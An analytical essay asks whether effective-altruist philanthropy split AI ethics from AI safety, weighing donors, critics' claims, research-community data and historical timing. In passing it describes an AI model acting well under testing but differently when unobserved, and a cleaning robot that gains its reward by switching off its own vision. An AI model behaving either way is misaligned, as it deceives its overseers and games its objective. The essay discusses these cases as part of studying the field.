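# Did Effective-Altruist Money Split AI Ethics from AI Safety?

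## The two research communities and the donors

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that work on the harm artificial intelligence can do. AI ethics covers research and advocacy on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, and on who should be held accountable for them. AI safety, in the narrower of its two common senses, works mainly on loss of control over highly capable AI, or on catastrophes it might cause. Much of the philanthropic money behind AI safety comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where its members calculate they will do the most good. Critics say this money is why the two communities are separate.

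If a company uses a model to rank job applicants, a researcher in AI ethics would ask whether the model ranks women below equally qualified men and, if it does, whether the company's past hiring records are the cause. The researcher would also ask whether applicants knew that a machine had scored them, whether a rejected applicant can contest the score, and whether the employer or the vendor is liable. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sort this kind of work into fairness (bias in data and models), accountability (which institution is responsible) and transparency (whether the people affected can understand the decision).

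Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known researchers in this tradition, co-led Google's ethical-AI team. She co-wrote a paper arguing that the biases of large language models result from a choice to put speed ahead of safety. According to Time, she lost her job in 2020 after refusing to take her name off the paper; she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

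A typical question in AI safety is whether a capable model can deceive the people who oversee it. A model could give acceptable answers during testing but act differently when nobody is checking. Its test record would then look the same as a safe model's. Some researchers therefore work on interpretability, which means tracing how a model's internal computations turn an input into an output. Others work on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise a system that knows more than they do.

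*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes an experimental design called sandwiching for testing such oversight. The experimenters pick a task on which the model does better than a lay supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good behaviour from the model using a new technique, such as having two copies of it debate and judging which one won. The expert then grades the result. The hope is that a technique that passes will also work where no human expert exists.

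Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers doubt that a model's outputs alone can settle either the hiring question or the deception question, because some kinds of discrimination depend on how an algorithm reaches its result. The two communities differ in how they explain a failure. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective and look for a better one. In their account, ethics researchers trace the failure to institutions whose past inequities the system now repeats at scale, and ask whose interests the objective served in the first place. They therefore favor regulation, institutional oversight and giving affected people a say in the design.

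The border is also blurred among individual researchers. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Of these papers, 2,874 had only safety terms, 2,959 had only ethics terms and 609 had both. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set had used both vocabularies. Keywords are a crude measure, since an author can use a term without belonging to any camp, and Roytburg and Miller find a much sharper separation in who writes with whom.

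### What "AI safety" covers

On the plainest reading, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception, AI safety covers every project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, including bias in hiring. They suspect that many safety researchers would agree if asked, but they collect evidence that the same people use the term more narrowly in practice. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, justified it by the danger that powerful AI might pose to civilisation. A 2021 paper by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined the field with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower usage the Catastrophic Conception. They also identify an Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and excludes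 philosophical arguments and proposals for licensing AI models.

They argue for the wide definition on the grounds that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and the results bear on ordinary harms as much as on catastrophes. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is what its training text contained, so a definition that covers only the instructions separates two forms of the same problem. The definition also influences whom researchers read and whom governments consult. If two teams ran similar experiments on a current model, only the team that presented its results as lessons about future systems would be doing AI safety under the narrow definition. That will usually be the team that already believed in the catastrophic outlook, so a funder who relied on the narrow definition would favour people with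 that belief even without asking about it.

Part of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is weaker than it looks, because they compare a community that ranks every project by the harm it should prevent with communities that do the same under an extra restriction. This setup almost guarantees that the unrestricted community does better, but real researchers under a wide label might rank projects badly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that catastrophic risks would then lose out by saying that work on them would keep its priority if it earned it on merit, though they suspect it would not. But "merit" here means harm prevented, and much of the disagreement between the two communities is about how to weigh a possible catastrophe against a harm already under way.

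Even the wide definition would leave out some of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions about who holds power over a system, and whether they hold it legitimately, are not naturally questions about harm. A rejected applicant, for example, may have a right to an explanation even if giving it prevents no further harm.

Others want to widen the term for more tactical reasons. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, found a large body of safety work on the immediate problems of current systems. It also warns that tying the term to human extinction may shut out researchers who come to the subject from elsewhere, and may lead people who doubt the extinction forecasts to resist safety measures. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) borrows a distinction from political philosophy between a concept such as justice, which nearly everyone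 accepts, and the competing conceptions people have of it. Someone can reject a particular conception of AI safety, with its picture of humanity's future, and still want AI to be safe.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that official documents such as the *International AI Safety Report* often use "safety" to cover the full range of risks from advanced AI. A government that creates a body with "AI safety" in its name has therefore not necessarily adopted the narrow agenda. "Ethics" is also ambiguous, because a duty to protect future generations is itself an ethical claim. The complaint about donors concerns AI safety in the narrow sense, the community organised around catastrophe and loss of control.

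### How effective altruism arrived at AI

Effective altruism (EA) began by asking where charity helps most, given a fixed amount of money or working time. Supporters' early answers included malaria nets, whose cost per life saved they could estimate. The movement's introduction, *What is effective altruism?*, also compares whole problems, a practice supporters call cause prioritisation. They look for problems that are large, tractable (so that effort makes a difference) and neglected. The introduction uses pandemics as its example. Terrorism killed around 500,000 people in fifty years and COVID-19 alone killed more than 21 million, yet the United States spends far more on counterterrorism than on preventing pandemics. By this reasoning, an extra dollar does more good if spent on preventing pandemics.

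Two further ideas led the movement to apply its method to AI. The first, longtermism, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. It follows fairly directly if people's interests count equally whenever they live and if trillions of people could be born in the future. The second is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermists prioritize such risks over almost everything else because they threaten all later generations at once. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, gives as examples a war fought with biological weapons, AI systems that seek power for themselves, and authoritarians who use surveillance and AI to make their ideology permanent. The last example is fairly close to what AI ethics researchers study.

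MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes how climate change fails to qualify as a core longtermist cause because, although it does great damage, above all to poor people, it probably would not wipe out humanity.

AI meets all three criteria, at least as the movement's introduction presents it. On scale, machines may match people at every task within this century, and in the worst case people could lose control of them for good. On neglect, by the introduction's count, a couple of hundred researchers work on alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems to human values, while tens of thousands work on making the systems more powerful. That count dates from a time when leading systems could manage only "limited conversation". On tractability, alignment needs advances in computer science, which donors can fund by building up a research field. The introduction lists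 "helping to create the field of AI alignment research" among the things people in EA have done.

Longtermism strengthens this argument but is not strictly necessary to it, because a loss of control within decades would harm people alive today. Not every effective altruist is persuaded, and many still give to global health or farm animal welfare. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence while people are starving.

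The neglect criterion makes cause and effect harder to establish. A donor who looks for problems that few others fund, and then funds one on a large scale, will provide much of the early money in that field, whether the field would have grown on its own or stayed tiny.

### Who the donors are

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through a foundation called Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*) and relies on Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs, to find and assess grants. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator that many effective altruists follow.

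In the statement announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) says it chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, which are the effective-altruist movement's own criteria in slightly different words. It adds that when a goal is hard to measure, such as lowering the chance of a global catastrophe, formal calculation helps less and it relies more on its staff's judgement. Grants to prevent AI catastrophe seem to fall into this group, so they would depend a good deal on the outlook of a few programme officers.

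In the same statement, the organisation claims that "we jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". Critics make nearly the same claim, but as a reproach, whereas the organisation is proud of it. The organisation also had reason to put its influence high, because it was inviting other wealthy donors to join its funds in that announcement. A companion post on the movement's forum, *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, confirms that support for the EA community continues, alongside a separate fund for AI.

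The FTX Future Fund belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said he had gone into business to give the proceeds away. MacAskill was one of its advisers. The fund was less than a year old when the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. Jaan Tallinn, one of the founding engineers of Skype, makes grants from his own fortune. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and gives to some EA causes, but he has his own long-standing interest in AI risk.

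Critics often group these donors with other rich people who worry about AI. MIT Technology Review's article mentions Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tuna within a few lines of Elon Musk, Peter Thiel's foundation and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum. Buterin, the Thiel Foundation and Tallinn have all given to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies the control of smarter-than-human AI. Such gifts show that the donors take the danger seriously, but not that they compared causes in the EA way or took advice from EA organisations. Musk called MacAskill's book on longtermism a close match for his own philosophy but never formally joined the EA movement, and MacAskill has said he worries that people confuse his philosophy with Musk's worldview.

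If wealthy technologists would have paid for research on AI catastrophe without effective altruism, then counting their gifts as EA money overstates the movement's role and hides another possible cause of the split. But EA writers may also have persuaded donors who never called themselves effective altruists, in which case leaving out those gifts would understate the movement's role. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) trace how career advice, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions spread the movement's ideas among researchers, and such channels could reach donors too.

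Critics accuse EA donors of creating a separate field of AI safety by drawing students away, funding the field's own forums and fellowships, and shaping how governments think about AI risk. The strong version of this charge is that no separate field would exist without their money. A weaker version is that the two communities already differed, and the money made the division larger and more lasting.

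## What the critics claim and how the claim can be tested

Gebru made the best-known statement of the charge in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Wired, 2022), an opinion essay published the month FTX went bankrupt. She writes that effective altruists have concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most of what people can do) is the world's most pressing problem, because it might exterminate humanity. She says they also think AGI is probably inevitable, so they try to make it beneficial. She names seven rich backers of that goal: Musk, Thiel, Buterin, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

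Gebru then argues that "research priorities follow the funding." Effective altruists found and fund institutes, think tanks, companies and research groups at elite universities. Their "community building grants" pay for recruiting at major colleges, where student chapters write curricula and teach classes on AI safety. She names Stanford, and the Washington Post later reported on the same recruiting. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, listed technical AI safety research and AI governance as its top recommended careers. A safety workshop then forthcoming at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, advertised the FTX Future Fund as its sponsor and offered $100,000 in best-paper awards, a sum Gebru had not seen in any academic discipline.

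Gebru argues in this essay that the money steers the whole field of AI and leads to harmful products. She does not claim that it divided AI ethics from AI safety. She traces a race to build ever larger language models back to OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI back to Musk and Thiel, who had both spoken at EA conferences and were among those who committed $1 billion to the company. This is the weakest part of her argument. One of her examples of the race is StabilityAI, a start-up that called OpenAI's safety restrictions "paternalistic", and she does not show that it received an EA grant. Her evidence about classes, grants and prizes is more specific, and it is the part that bears on how researchers sorted themselves into two communities.

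### Money and ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres widened the argument in a 2024 *First Monday* paper that groups seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL* page, the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue, in their summary on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, that the drive to build AGI is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics and that the people behind this drive use the language of safety to escape accountability.

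At *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, an event hosted by the news site Truthdig, Torres explained the need for an acronym. The same few people appeared under several of the seven headings, and spelling out every person's ties made the paper unmanageable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, helped to found longtermism, and his Future of Humanity Institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

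Torres went further in a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), which also included Ahmed and the two editors of the First Monday special issue that carried the TESCREAL paper. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety there, said that AI safety "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement", as did the leading AI companies. Torres added that without these ideologies, people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI today. Torres's main example was DeepMind, whose founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg already held these ideas when they started the company. Google bought it in 2014, hoping for profit.

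That is a claim about ideas, and it is in some tension with the claim about money. If people already believed in the danger and promise of AGI when they went looking for backers, the donors helped spread that belief but didn't start it. Torres's history could therefore be entirely right even if the strong version of the charge against the donors is wrong.

The "TESCREAL" label also makes it harder to say whose money is at issue. Brennan, in the *Asterisk* magazine article *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describes it as covering a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether it tells us anything. DAIR's reading list on the subject files a cryptocurrency fortune's gift to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict AI rules, under "TESCREAL donation". A critic who counts such gifts mixes EA donors with other rich technologists.

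### How the AI safety community keeps itself going

The most detailed academic account is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, which appeared in the same special issue. It examines how people who work on AI safety develop and maintain a community through their social, intellectual and organisational practices. It argues that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into what it calls an "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

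Their study is qualitative. They trace the origins of three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself), examine four sites where the community gains members and produces claims, and review outsiders' criticisms of the community. This kind of study can show how a community works and which of its activities depend on donors, but it cannot estimate how many people would have worked on something else without a given grant.

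The first site is web forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to spend her career on reducing risks from AI. She ends up building language models at a technology company and reading the forums' safety papers in her spare time. Ahmed and colleagues say this approximates a path real people take. If so, it is close to what the critics mean by drawing off students, since she began with a general interest in ethics. But the student is invented, and we can't tell from her story what she would have joined without the safety group.

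The second site is forecasting, in which members put dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of AGI. The third is research papers, some of which circulate on the forums where people also discuss careers. The fourth is prize competitions, in which a sponsor chooses a question and pays for good answers. Ahmed and colleagues argue that community-building and the production of knowledge reinforce each other. This is plausible, because a forecast that AGI is near can make a safety career look urgent, people who take up that career write papers, and they can see from the prizes which questions sponsors will pay for.

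Ahmed told Hendrix that she began the work because of Bankman-Fried's rise in 2022. She had met people with these ideas throughout graduate school at Berkeley and thought of them as tightly clustered but outside the mainstream, and she expected the new money to boost them. She also described computer science professors who used FTX Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching, and who regarded the money as an ordinary research grant and did not ask what ideological project lay behind it. These professors matter to the causal question because a donor who picks only fellow believers would not have picked them. It is a separate question whether the grants changed what they believed or whom they worked with afterwards.

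A small pilot study is consistent with the view that AI safety researchers rarely have outsiders check their work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. The evidence is thin, with only ten papers and one coder, and nobody coded AI ethics papers in the same way for comparison.

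The larger study has the same gap. Ahmed and colleagues say they will not explore parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, because their aim is to describe the AI safety community. That is reasonable for a description, but testing for a split requires studying both communities. AI ethics researchers also share values and methods, so they may well form an epistemic community by the same definition, with their own gathering places and reading lists. If they do, having such things is not evidence of a donor's influence. A study of one community also cannot show how many people moved between the two, or whether the two grew further apart. The paper therefore lacks the comparison needed to prove that money divided the field.

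*Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power"* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024) argues that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications will print. Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that she belonged to what one might call the AI ethics community and knew of many papers about power that had not found a publisher. She and Jacob Metcalf gathered them into one issue, and the contributors helped to review one another's work. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had found such papers too negative or too general about people, which he disputes. Even if he is right, the main academic case against the AI safety community comes from its rivals. The editors also did on a small scale what they describe the AI safety community doing, since they created their own outlet after established ones rejected the work, though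 they mention no wealthy patron.

### What effective altruists replied

Someone posted Gebru's Wired essay on the effective altruism forum, and most of the replies are not about her argument. The person who posted it called for a database of "misinformation targeting EA". Another member opposed the idea, arguing that effective altruists' time is valuable and that careful readers would see through bad-faith attacks anyway. That may be sensible advice about publicity, but it doesn't answer any of her points.

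A third member engaged with the substance, accepting Gebru's earlier case that existing systems harm marginalised groups but arguing that she was wrong to blame effective altruism for those harms. The commenter thought Gebru had inferred from the overlap between AI investors and safety donors that the research must serve the investors' financial interests, and that this inference fails. The commenter is right that a donor's other investments do not by themselves corrupt a research programme. But Gebru's main claim is that the donors are funding an ideology they sincerely hold, which could be true even if they do not profit from the research. The commenter also suggested that effective altruists could best prove her wrong by working on the harms she listed, such as propaganda, exploited data workers and the carbon footprint of training. None of the three members disputed the campus grants,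 the classes or the prize money.

Other EA writers have been friendlier. The forum post *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors* describes researchers such as Gebru and Margaret Mitchell as natural allies who deserve as much support as possible after their dismissal from Google. It also quotes a tweet in which Gebru wrote of "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit". The post's friendliness does not refute the charge about money either, but Gebru's tweet suggests that the two communities can stay apart because some of their members dislike what the others believe.

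### The strong and the weak version

Most of the critics' evidence, and some of their statements, fit the weak version of the charge better than the strong one. Ahmed expected a boost to an existing community, and Ahmed and colleagues date the start of a robust community to the early 2000s. Metcalf comes closer to the strong version when he tells Hendrix that people with money have built a "funnel" that pulls scientists and policy people into one ideology and hides other paths. His example is EA-funded fellowships in Congress. But such a funnel could be widening an existing division.

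More recent versions of the claim differ in how much they depend on donors. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed emphasises money. She says that belief in AGI as the solution to social problems attracts "far more funding" than work on everyday harms, and that philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, where some of these journalists arrive with AI safety ideas. Roytburg and Miller say only that effective altruism heavily influences the field's direction, after tracing its origins to philosophers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, make an argument that does not depend on how safety researchers are funded. They want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to the way institutions embed AI, and they directly criticise the assumptions behind existential-risk arguments.

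Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which let them escape academia's baggage but perhaps lose some of its strengths. Donors may well have funded that ecosystem, but researchers wanting to leave academia anyway is a different cause from donors luring them out.

One well-documented AI safety community that formed and lasted without EA money would refute the strong version. The weak version is harder to refute because it allows for earlier differences and claims only that the money added to them. That makes it more plausible but less informative, unless its supporters say how much the money added.

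### How selection can imitate influence

Suppose a survey finds that researchers with EA grants are far more worried about AI catastrophe than researchers without them. This would not prove that the grants changed the recipients' minds, as an invented example shows.

Suppose there are 200 new researchers, half of whom already think catastrophe is the most important problem in AI, while the other half think discrimination is. A donor who cares about catastrophe interviews them and awards 50 fellowships, 45 of which go to people in the first half. Nobody changes their mind. In a survey the next year, 90% of the fellows will put catastrophe first, compared with 55 of the 150 others, or about 37%. The gap is more than 50 percentage points, and the money caused none of it. If the donor had chosen the 50 fellows by lottery, about half of each group would put catastrophe first.

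This is selection, because the donor chose people who already agreed, and it seriously weakens the case for treating grantees' beliefs as evidence of influence. The money may still have had an effect. If 20 of those 45 fellows would otherwise have left research for software jobs, the donor increased the catastrophe-minded group from 80 members to 100 without changing anyone's mind.

Selection can also separate people who never change their views. Researchers measure this separation by homophily, the share of collaborations that link people in the same group. Suppose all 200 researchers have the same number of collaborators. If they choose them at random, about half of all collaborations will link people who agree. Suppose instead that the 50 fellows share a building and work only with each other, while the other 150 work among themselves. About 82% of random pairings among the fellows will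 then link people who agree, compared with about 53% among the rest, and overall homophily will rise from about 50% to about 60%. If the fellows had been chosen by lottery, it would have stayed at about 50%, even with the same building and budget.

The usual defence is that donors merely fund people who already agree with them. That is an answer to the claim of indoctrination, but not much of one to the weaker claim that the money widened the split, because choosing like-minded people and housing them together can widen it.

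### Four tests

The easiest test to state is timing. If EA money created the division, the division should have come after the money. This can be checked by comparing the dates of the first large grants with the dates when signs of separation appeared, such as separate meetings and separate circles of co-authors. If the two communities were already apart before the grants, the strong version of the claim is much less plausible, and the weak version can hold only if the gap grew afterwards. Even if the division followed the money, that would not prove the money caused it. Donors look for fields where their money can achieve something, so they may fund a field because it is already growing. Other events can also coincide with the money. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT on the day Gebru's essay came out, and public attention to every kind of AI risk rose in the following months.

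Another way to test the claim is to look at what happened when a major donor disappeared. Ahmed told Hendrix that, while working on the paper, she had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. FTX collapsed and its Future Fund closed, but by 2024 the community was larger than ever, so it evidently did not depend on that one donor. Open Philanthropy was still giving, however, so the episode is weak evidence of what would have happened if all EA money had stopped.

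The next test is whether the sums were large compared with what the other community received. Anyone who adds them up, as the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt has done for AI safety, must first decide what to include. Gebru's essay in Wired lists grants and prizes alongside the $1 billion that backers committed to OpenAI and the $704 million that Anthropic raised in 2021. Investors in Anthropic were funding a company that would sell products, and a total that includes their money would make almost any academic field look poor. A fair comparison sets grants against grants, and it also has to count the ethics research that universities and governments ordinarily support. Even then, the size of the funding is weak evidence of its effect, because a few salaries can decide whether a field with a dozen researchers survives, while a much larger sum may change little once the field has thousands.

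The counterfactual test is to find out what the recruits would have done without the grants. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that in a 2023 survey 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation the funder was supporting among their top four influences. This is evidence that the programmes reached people and that people valued them, but weaker evidence that the programmes were necessary. A student who credits a university group might have found the same books and forums a year later without it, and people who never took up the work are unlikely to be in such a survey. The funder also has an interest in the answer. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one would deal with part of the problem, since the two groups should be much alike.

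Testing the claim of a split also requires knowing what recruits to AI safety would otherwise have done. The accusation that AI safety draws students away from AI ethics is true only of recruits who would have studied problems such as discriminatory hiring tools. Someone who would otherwise have become a software engineer adds to AI safety without reducing the number of people in AI ethics. Survey data on why people entered AI safety are not enough alone to distinguish these two groups.

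The last test, specificity, is whether the division also appears where EA money is absent. If researchers in countries, companies or disciplines without such grants divide along the same lines, something else can produce the division. If they divide only where the grants went, and the places are otherwise similar, the charge gains a good deal of support. One difficulty is that other institutions also influence who works together. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology conference paper from 2026, maps collaborations in AI safety and finds that researchers with mixed credentials link universities to for-profit companies. A company with an interest in controlling its own models might hire safety researchers regardless of what the philanthropists did.

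It is also hard to find places that EA money and ideas have not reached. Researchers anywhere can read the forums for free. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum members advise each other not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. She contrasted this with the disclosures that accompany research funded by the tobacco industry. If such links stay hidden, a comparison will count some funded researchers as unfunded and will tend to understate the effect of the money.

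## Where each community came from before the large grants

Large EA grants for AI safety began in 2016. On 6 May that year, Holden Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy, which he ran, planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell and had doubted the case for such work for years. The timing test therefore depends on how far apart the two research communities were by 2016.

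### AI safety before Open Philanthropy

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He later began to worry that a machine much smarter than people might be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

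In his 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", Nick Bostrom described a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. He used the word "ethical" in the title, so "ethics" did not yet mark a rival camp. His book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience in 2014.

Effective altruism is younger than both the institute and the paper. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, an essay by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, dates the movement's formal start to the launch of the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2012. The institute already had wealthy backers by then. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Peter Thiel became a key donor between 2004 and 2009. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on a longevity website and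 so a weak source, mentions $100,000 in matching funds in 2006 and more than $1.6 million in all. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* confirms that the Thiel Foundation is among its largest donors, and MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Jaan Tallinn with another $1.6 million over the years.

These sums kept a very small organisation going. MIRI's summer 2015 fundraiser was the biggest in its history, and its director reported that it raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400 each (Soares, 2015). He made the appeal on the effective altruism forum, so some of the donors were probably effective altruists giving their own money.

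GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) says people had asked several times what a donation to the Singularity Institute was worth. Its writer was also interested in the institute's circle because many members thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained that GiveWell did not recommend the institute. He thought its claims for the importance of its own work were wrong and badly argued, and that the work might even make a catastrophe more likely. According to Karnofsky, the institute's director read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky had also rejected the argument that the institute's goal mattered so much that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. Four years later,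 he recalled that most of the institute's supporters he met had relied on this one argument.

The person who later directed the largest EA grants to AI safety considered the field in 2012 and decided not to support it, and the field continued without him. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a news report from September 2016, gives part of the credit for changing his mind to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. In January 2015 the institute held a conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico. It then published an open letter on making AI beneficial, which thousands of people signed, and started a three-year grant programme. Elon Musk provided most of the money and Open Philanthropy some of the rest. An institute whose grant programme ran mostly on Musk's money thus helped to persuade the EA donor, which is the reverse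 of the influence critics describe.

Weiss-Blatt argues that effective altruism's leaders cared most about AI catastrophe from the beginning and used global poverty to attract recruits. She quotes MacAskill writing in 2012 that existential risk "dwarfed" global poverty if one took the arguments seriously, and Yudkowsky writing in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him mainly because it brought people to "the actual plot". She also claims that the founders planned to mislead donors from day one. Forum comments by a handful of people do not establish that, and MacAskill's read more like a description of how people change their minds. But the comments do show that AI safety and effective altruism had mixed for years before 2016, and that some safety advocates were recruiting from effective altruism before effective altruists had much money to give them.

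In the second half of 2016, Open Philanthropy made its first big grant to the field, $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. This brought the organisation's total giving on AI risk to about $7.5 million, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's repost of a news report (2016). Russell had been arguing publicly for some time before the grant that the goals of very capable machines must match human values.

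### AI ethics before 2016

The older line of work began with people who had no ties to research on superintelligence or to the donors who funded it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, in the 1960s and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In a 1976 book he argued that people should not hand certain decisions over to computers, even if computers can make them. Computer ethics became an academic specialty over the next two decades, and in 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum described how computer systems can systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain people.

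The two histories overlap even this far back. Norbert Wiener, whom many historians regard as the founder of computer ethics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they want. Safety researchers now quote this as an early statement of their own problem. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces both fields to a shared background in technology ethics, safety engineering, and science and technology studies (the study of how technology and society shape each other). According to the paper, AI safety drew its first ideas about alignment from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, while AI ethics came out of longer traditions of studying how algorithms affect society.

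Machine-learning researchers took up these questions as a group in December 2014, when Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a one-day workshop in Montreal, as mathbabe's *FATML and next Saturday's Eric Garner protest* (2014) records. NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the workshop's official description, presents it as a response to a White House report on big data from earlier that year. The report had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and called for more technical expertise to stop this. The workshop's questions were therefore fairly technical, such as how a classifier could stay accurate while losing its discriminatory biases, and whether anyone could test an existing system for compliance with a policy.

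Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician behind the mathbabe blog, spoke on the closing panel. She wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that she knew of nobody else working on these questions when she left her job in 2011 to study them. Friedman and Nissenbaum had already worked on them, but her account gives an idea of how few people in her profession were interested. According to Benthall's *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, this workshop and several like it grew into a full conference, which first met in February 2018.

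In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of software that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. "Machine Bias" found that the software was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as likely to reoffend as it was white ones. The investigation became the young field's best-known example. It appeared in the same month as Open Philanthropy's announcement.

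### How "Concrete Problems" set fairness aside

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, did more than any other paper to make AI safety respectable among machine-learning researchers. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote it while working at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper is about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had a certain goal in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its own vision so that it never finds any.

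On the first page the authors write that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" but will discuss "another class of problem". Near the end they return to privacy and fairness, cite research on discrimination by hiring algorithms, and say they expect "fruitful intersection" with their own topics. They treat fairness as a neighbouring subject that would need its own survey, and do not argue that it matters less or that other people should stop working on it.

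The definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* doesn't exclude fairness problems. An employer who wants the best candidates and gets a hiring model that marks down women has had an accident in this sense. One of the paper's proposed experiments is a speech recogniser that detects when it is likely to be wrong about accented speech, which is a question of fairness for people with accents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later found real cases that fit three of the paper's problems, to show what a list organised around the technical design process overlooks. The definition does exclude systems that work as their designers intended but that nobody should have built, which was the kind Weizenbaum worried about.

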